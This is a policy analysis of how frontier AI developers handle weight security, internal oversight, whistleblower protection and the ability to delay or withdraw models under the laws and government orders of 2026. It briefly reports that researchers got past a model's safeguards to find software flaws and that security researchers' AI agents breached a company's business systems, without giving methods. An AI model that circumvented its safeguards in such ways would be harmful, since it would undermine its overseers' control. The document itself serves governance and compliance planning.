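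Anthropic's security standard of May 2025 was designed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but it did not cover insiders with persistent access to the systems that handle the weights, which would leave it short of level 3 on insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing defences good enough for that model.

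### Two incidents in autumn 2026

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

If the accusation is true, encryption would not have helped. A thief could learn from a recording who has access to the weights and how the company protects them, so the defence has to start with the staff. The Code's background checks and integrity tests address this risk, but they can miss someone who becomes disloyal after joining.

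In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had used a supplier's software to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

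That outcome is consistent with a company keeping its business systems separate from the systems that hold its weights. But salary records and messages would help an attacker decide whom to bribe or impersonate. A 12-hour intrusion can also be over before staff return the next morning. Based on the published facts, no state would have required a report of either incident, because nobody reached the weights and nobody was hurt.

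### Who can stop a release

Signatories of the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. The Code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it does the following:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises risk management.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their own work creates.
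- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, has no responsibility for research or products.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the arrangements work.

The separate risk executive matters most just before a launch, when a head of product whose bonus depends on the release has a reason to treat a score of 42 percent as close enough to an action level of 40. The Code also requires the board to oversee whether risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power, since an executive without a testing budget can do little.

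The states require much less. A framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews assessments before release, but the company does not need a board committee or a separate risk executive. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will examine whether the company has designated senior people to do this work and given them real authority.

Neither the Code nor the state laws give the risk executive a veto. A company can add one in its own framework by requiring both the head of product and the risk executive to approve a release. If they disagree, the board committee decides in writing before the launch. This may delay the launch by a few days, but it gives an auditor a written record of the disagreement to examine. This arrangement helps little if one founder controls the board.

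There is little public evidence that companies work this way. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median company scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. But OpenAI paused Astra, so its staff or managers were able to hold back a valuable model.

### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

A board usually hears what executives choose to pass on. Whistleblower laws protect employees who go over their managers' heads.

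SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate. California's general labour law also protects every employee who reports a violation of law, including a breach of the company's own framework.

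*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, finds several gaps in the law. It is unclear who counts as a "covered" employee, which might include most security staff or only a small safety team. The law leaves out contractors, although companies often hire them to attack models and evaluate safety. Employees can rarely estimate with confidence whether a danger would reach the law's high threshold for a catastrophe.

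SB 53 would probably not protect a contractor in San Francisco who reports that a model will guide a criminal step by step through shutting down a hospital's computers, because the contractor isn't an employee and a human directs the attack. New York's general whistleblower law would be more likely to protect a contractor in New York who reports the same danger, since it covers contractors and dangers to public health, including serious harm to a single person.

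SB 53 favors covered employees who sue over retaliation. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is only $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as a large developer.

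Illinois will have nearly the same rules from January 2027, but without California's burden-of-proof provision. Covered employees there will also be able to report to the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of SB 315. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

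The first version of New York's RAISE Act protected whistleblowers. It required posted notices and let workers ask a court for an injunction, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators later removed these protections, and CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity.

New York's general whistleblower law may have made the section seem unnecessary. Caffera (2021) explains in *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* that private-sector workers need only reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or endangering the public to be protected. The law expects them to raise the matter with the employer before going to the authorities. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, such as a reasonable belief that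 a supervisor would destroy evidence.

In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of EU law they learn of through their work. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation. Signatories of the Code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year as one example of how to do this. Workers can also report directly to the AI Office through an online tool.

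### One internal channel for all of them

SB 53 and SB 315 require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU directive also requires internal channels and sets its own deadlines. One channel can serve all these laws if it follows the strictest rule on each point.

| Feature | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| Open to all staff, and to contractors and former workers | Goes beyond the states' minimum; the EU directive protects these groups |
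| Accepts anonymous reports | California and Illinois |
| Acknowledges a report within 7 days | EU directive |
| Updates the reporter every month | California and Illinois; also meets the directive's three-month limit for feedback |
| Sends reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused | California and Illinois |
| Gives an impartial person the job of following up | EU directive |
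| Posts a notice at every workplace and sends a written one each year | New York requires posting, the Code suggests yearly notice, and California and Illinois accept either |
| Lists outside authorities and never requires internal reporting first | Safest reading of all the laws, with a note explaining New York's rule |

Since the channel must accept anonymous reports, its software should not log who sends them. The company can also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, which would close a gap that LawAI identifies in California's law. The law requires companies to let covered employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" the report. An employee who honestly makes a poorly founded report could therefore be left unprotected if a manager found out who sent it.

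The channel costs little, but a report made through it can't force anyone to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when no law has been broken. In that case, the quarterly report to directors may be the warning most likely to have an effect.

### Where self-interest stops

A company has reason to protect its weights even if no law requires it, because a rival that stole them could get the product of an expensive training run for almost nothing. But much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. It will also have less reason to protect an old model that no longer earns much, although the model may still be dangerous.

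The argument weakens further for developers who publish their weights, because they give up secrecy on purpose. The Code's security duties end when a company publishes a model's weights. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so more of the older closed models will become exempt as openly released models improve.

A developer that publishes its model weights still needs to secure them before release. Otherwise, a thief could take the model before the company has decided whether publishing it is safe, or a saboteur could plant a hidden flaw in the file that thousands of people later download. Internal oversight matters more for such a developer, because the developer can't recall other people's copies or add a filter to them after a bad decision.

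Whistleblower protection depends on law more than weight security or internal oversight does. A company can voluntarily set up a reporting channel, but the managers who promise not to retaliate may be the ones an employee is accusing.

### The four tests and the five futures

All three practices are widely demanded, although only the Code specifies much about security or oversight. They reduce risk even when no law requires them, with the limits just described. They are also easy to adapt, because thieves use the same methods whatever the law, and lawyers can quickly update the list of outside authorities. The main legal risk comes from security promises in a published framework, and integrity tests of staff may raise privacy problems in Europe.

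| Future | Weight security | Internal oversight | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | A minimum for the Code's signatories; the company's own promises in the states | Detailed under the Code, brief in the states | One channel, several outside authorities |
| US federal minimum | States can add to the federal framework duty | States can add requirements | State protections continue |
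| US federal-only rule | A federal framework replaces the state ones | The same | State protections probably survive, but there are fewer state duties whose breach staff can report |
| Government approval of releases | Officials would probably want proof of security before approving a model | Officials would want to know who signed the application | More valuable, because staff could warn of a misleading application |
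| Deregulation | The EU's duties and commercial self-interest | The Code for its signatories, otherwise the company's choice | General employment law and the EU directive |

The whistleblower entry for the federal-only rule is based on the July text of the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause covers disclosure, audits and incident reports but not employment. If Congress preempted California's framework duty, an employee could no longer report a breach of it as a violation of state law. But California's general labour law also protects reports of federal violations, so the employee could report a breach of the federal duty instead.

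## The ability to delay, limit or withdraw a model

A risk executive's veto does little if the company can't carry it out, which is hardest when millions of people already use the model. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure. A developer can release a risky model without breaking these laws if it follows its own framework and describes the risks honestly. Officials' newest demands are to examine models before release, and sometimes to hold them back or take them off the market.

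### Restraint leaves the statutes and returns

State lawmakers first proposed and later abandoned SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which CSIS counts among that bill's most controversial provisions, and the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases.

The European Commission has a new power to restrict or recall a model. Before using it, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the company under Article 93 of the AI Act, so a developer would probably get some warning.

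On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release may come later. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

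### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners. On 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive under export control law that barred access by any foreign national, including those in the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

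Anthropic cut off every customer's access to the model that evening, although the order was aimed at only some users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that account, and outsiders have no government account to compare it with.

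The models returned in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, though customers of the big cloud platforms waited longer. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models, and staff to help test them.

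Some critics blamed the government, and others blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." A developer can't solve this by playing down the danger, because the state laws forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can prepare an agreed way to judge how serious a reported weakness is.

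Anthropic has proposed scoring each "jailbreak", or method of getting past safeguards, on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on how much capability it unlocks.

### Whether voluntary review has become a licence

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but the steps together amount to one. He worries that a president could secretly favour one company or give one political party early access. *What Should Be Done* (2026),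 from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view of the system in June. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based".

Just Security, an online law journal, makes the best case against the licensing label. The order creates no licence, and the president could not lawfully create one without statutory authority. But export controls do rest on a statute, and a company that receives a "voluntary" request must weigh weeks off the market against a lawsuit it might win much later. Conner is right about the pressure on companies, though nobody outside the government can say how regularly it reviews releases.

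The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article, lists what remained unknown in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer that joins may still share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could directly conflict with testing abroad, since the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and the EU's AI Office can demand to evaluate a model itself. A developer should ask for written permission to share models with both before it joins.

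### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would bind the company as soon as officials served it. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too close.

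Suppose officials serve a provisional order on 1 June 2028. The company would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse by 16 July, but a final order issued on 15 July would last until 13 October, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so the company could lose its model for six weeks before a judge considered the reasons for the order. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

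Unlike the June letter as Anthropic describes it, an order would at least have to describe the danger, give a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not have prevented the June episode, because the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as the state laws' threshold. The Commerce Department could cite a lesser security concern and use export controls again.

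### What companies have held back themselves

In April, before any official asked it to, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly in less than three months. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

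There is some doubt about how necessary the restriction was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in its ability to find them was unclear. Anthropic has kept the restriction anyway. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

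Anthropic's six-week training delay in November was voluntary too. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. On these figures, the world gains one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Amodei is describing what one company loses by the delay, so his statement and the estimate can both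 be true. The estimate doesn't count the benefit of training the next model behind better security.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes legislation with five principles. One would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait in its own work.

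| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

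OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

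perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would not prevent that.

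David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. It deserves weight because mandatory tests and evaluators inside the company would cost a small developer proportionally more. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as one would expect if the leaders shared an interest. But other parts of Amodei's position don't fit the charge well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei asks Congress to let states go further in most areas and to leave companies' liability for harm intact, and a company seeking shelter from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either.

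Mowshowitz argues from the other side that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while holding itself to safety standards that remain "woefully inadequate". A developer can't settle this dispute, but it can prepare anyway. If it can delay, limit and withdraw its models, it can comply with any of these proposals.

### Building the ability in advance

A staged release starts with a few users and adds more as evidence accumulates. This limits the damage from a mistake but finds rare problems slowly. Suppose one user in 100,000 discovers a serious weakness in a given week. With 1,000 users, the chance that anyone finds it that week is about 1 percent, and with a million users it is almost certain. The first users should therefore include people the company pays to attack the model.

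Tiers of access let a company limit a release without withdrawing it. For each account, the company records the type of organisation, the country and any vetting. Checking the nationality of every member of the public would be intrusive and slow, but a business customer could confirm who uses its account. With these records, Anthropic might have kept some American organisations connected in June.

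A company should have an older model with its own weights ready to take over. Section 8 would extend an emergency order to every modified version of the named model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the company could not comply by fine-tuning the banned model or training a smaller replacement on its answers.

Customer contracts should allow the company to suspend a model without notice when an authority orders it or the company finds a serious danger. They should name a fallback model, set out any refund, and require cloud platforms that host the model to suspend it just as quickly. The customer should choose the fallback. For example, a hospital that has validated one model may prefer no answer to an answer from another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns customers that switching models may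 require them to review their validation procedures, data restrictions and legal duties again.

The release schedule also needs slack. Testing for the Code's suggested 20 business days and then giving the government 30 days would take more than eight weeks, longer than the seven weeks between two of Anthropic's releases this autumn. Running the two periods at the same time would take about a month. Sales staff should promise customers a release quarter rather than a specific date.

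### The first 48 hours after an order

Suppose that a letter like Anthropic's reaches a developer at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and takes effect at once.

| Time after the letter | What the company does | What it needs to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The lawyer on call confirms that the order is genuine and lists the models, people and uses it covers. The executive responsible for safety decides how to comply. | An address that someone reads at weekends, and a deputy for each role |
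| Hours 1 to 4 | Engineers block the model for customers, then for staff and internal agents. Cloud platforms do the same. | A list of every route to the model, including alternative names that point to it |
| Hours 4 to 12 | Engineers move customers who agreed to it onto the older model. Support staff tell everyone what has happened. | A rehearsed switch and a drafted notice |
| Hours 12 to 24 | Staff search the logs for remaining use and for tasks that agents left half finished. | Logs that cover partners' platforms |
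| Hours 24 to 48 | Evaluators reproduce the alleged problem and compare it with what other models can do. Lawyers prepare a reply and tell other regulators. | Test transcripts and a named contact in each authority |

The company should block everybody first and restore access for exceptions later, since every hour spent sorting users could be a violation. It should also record when access stopped and what replaced it, as Greenberg Traurig advises customers to do.

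Withdrawing a model can cause failures if the older model replacing it has too little computing capacity. Suppose the older model already receives 5 million requests an hour and its servers can handle 6 million. If the withdrawn model's 4 million requests an hour all move to it, 3 million an hour will fail until engineers load the older model onto the servers that the newer one has left idle. A company that rehearses this switch twice a year will know how long it takes.

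Agents need separate treatment because they can lose access to the model partway through a task. An agent moving a customer's database may leave some records in the old location and the rest in the new one, and a weaker replacement model may not be able to finish the job. Agents should save their progress often enough for a person to take over.

### Weights that nobody can recall

These measures don't work for a model whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

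Pindyck's argument for waiting applies most strongly here, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible and the developer can still publish them next year. A developer that intends to publish weights can first sell access to the model on its own servers for several months, and publish only if serious weaknesses have stopped appearing. Waiting sacrifices some of the early goodwill and outside research that open release brings. Attackers who can retrain the model will still find weaknesses that hosted users could not, so testers should also try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model before publication.

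### The four tests and the five futures

No American statute yet requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model, but officials in Brussels and Washington can both force a withdrawal, and signatories of the Code of Practice may not proceed with a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. Being able to withdraw a model reduces risk even where no law requires it, because a weakness found after release keeps doing harm until someone fixes it or stops the model. The software and contract terms are cheap to adapt. The main costs are spare computing capacity and lost sales, and the company should decide in advance how much of each it will accept. The main legal risk comes from customers whose contracts don't cover withdrawal. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could also face antitrust complaints, which is one reason to prefer legislation.

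| Future | Who could demand restraint | Effect on the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes | The Commission in the EU, and federal officials under export control law | Access records by country let the company withdraw a model from one market only |
| US federal minimum | The Secretary of Commerce, if emergency orders survive in the bill, and perhaps stricter states | The plan needs a hearing request within ten days |
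| US federal-only rule | The Secretary alone within the US, under the July text | The same plan, with fewer authorities to answer |
| Government approval of releases | Officials, before every release | Slack in the schedule becomes essential, and staged release may become a condition of approval |
| Deregulation | The Commission, customers and the company's own board | The plan protects against faults that the company finds itself |

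The deregulation row may be too optimistic, because the administration that withdrew Fable 5 had opposed AI regulation throughout its term and needed no new statute to act. Even a developer that expects Congress to repeal every frontier law should keep a tested fallback model and have someone available to answer a government letter on a Friday evening.
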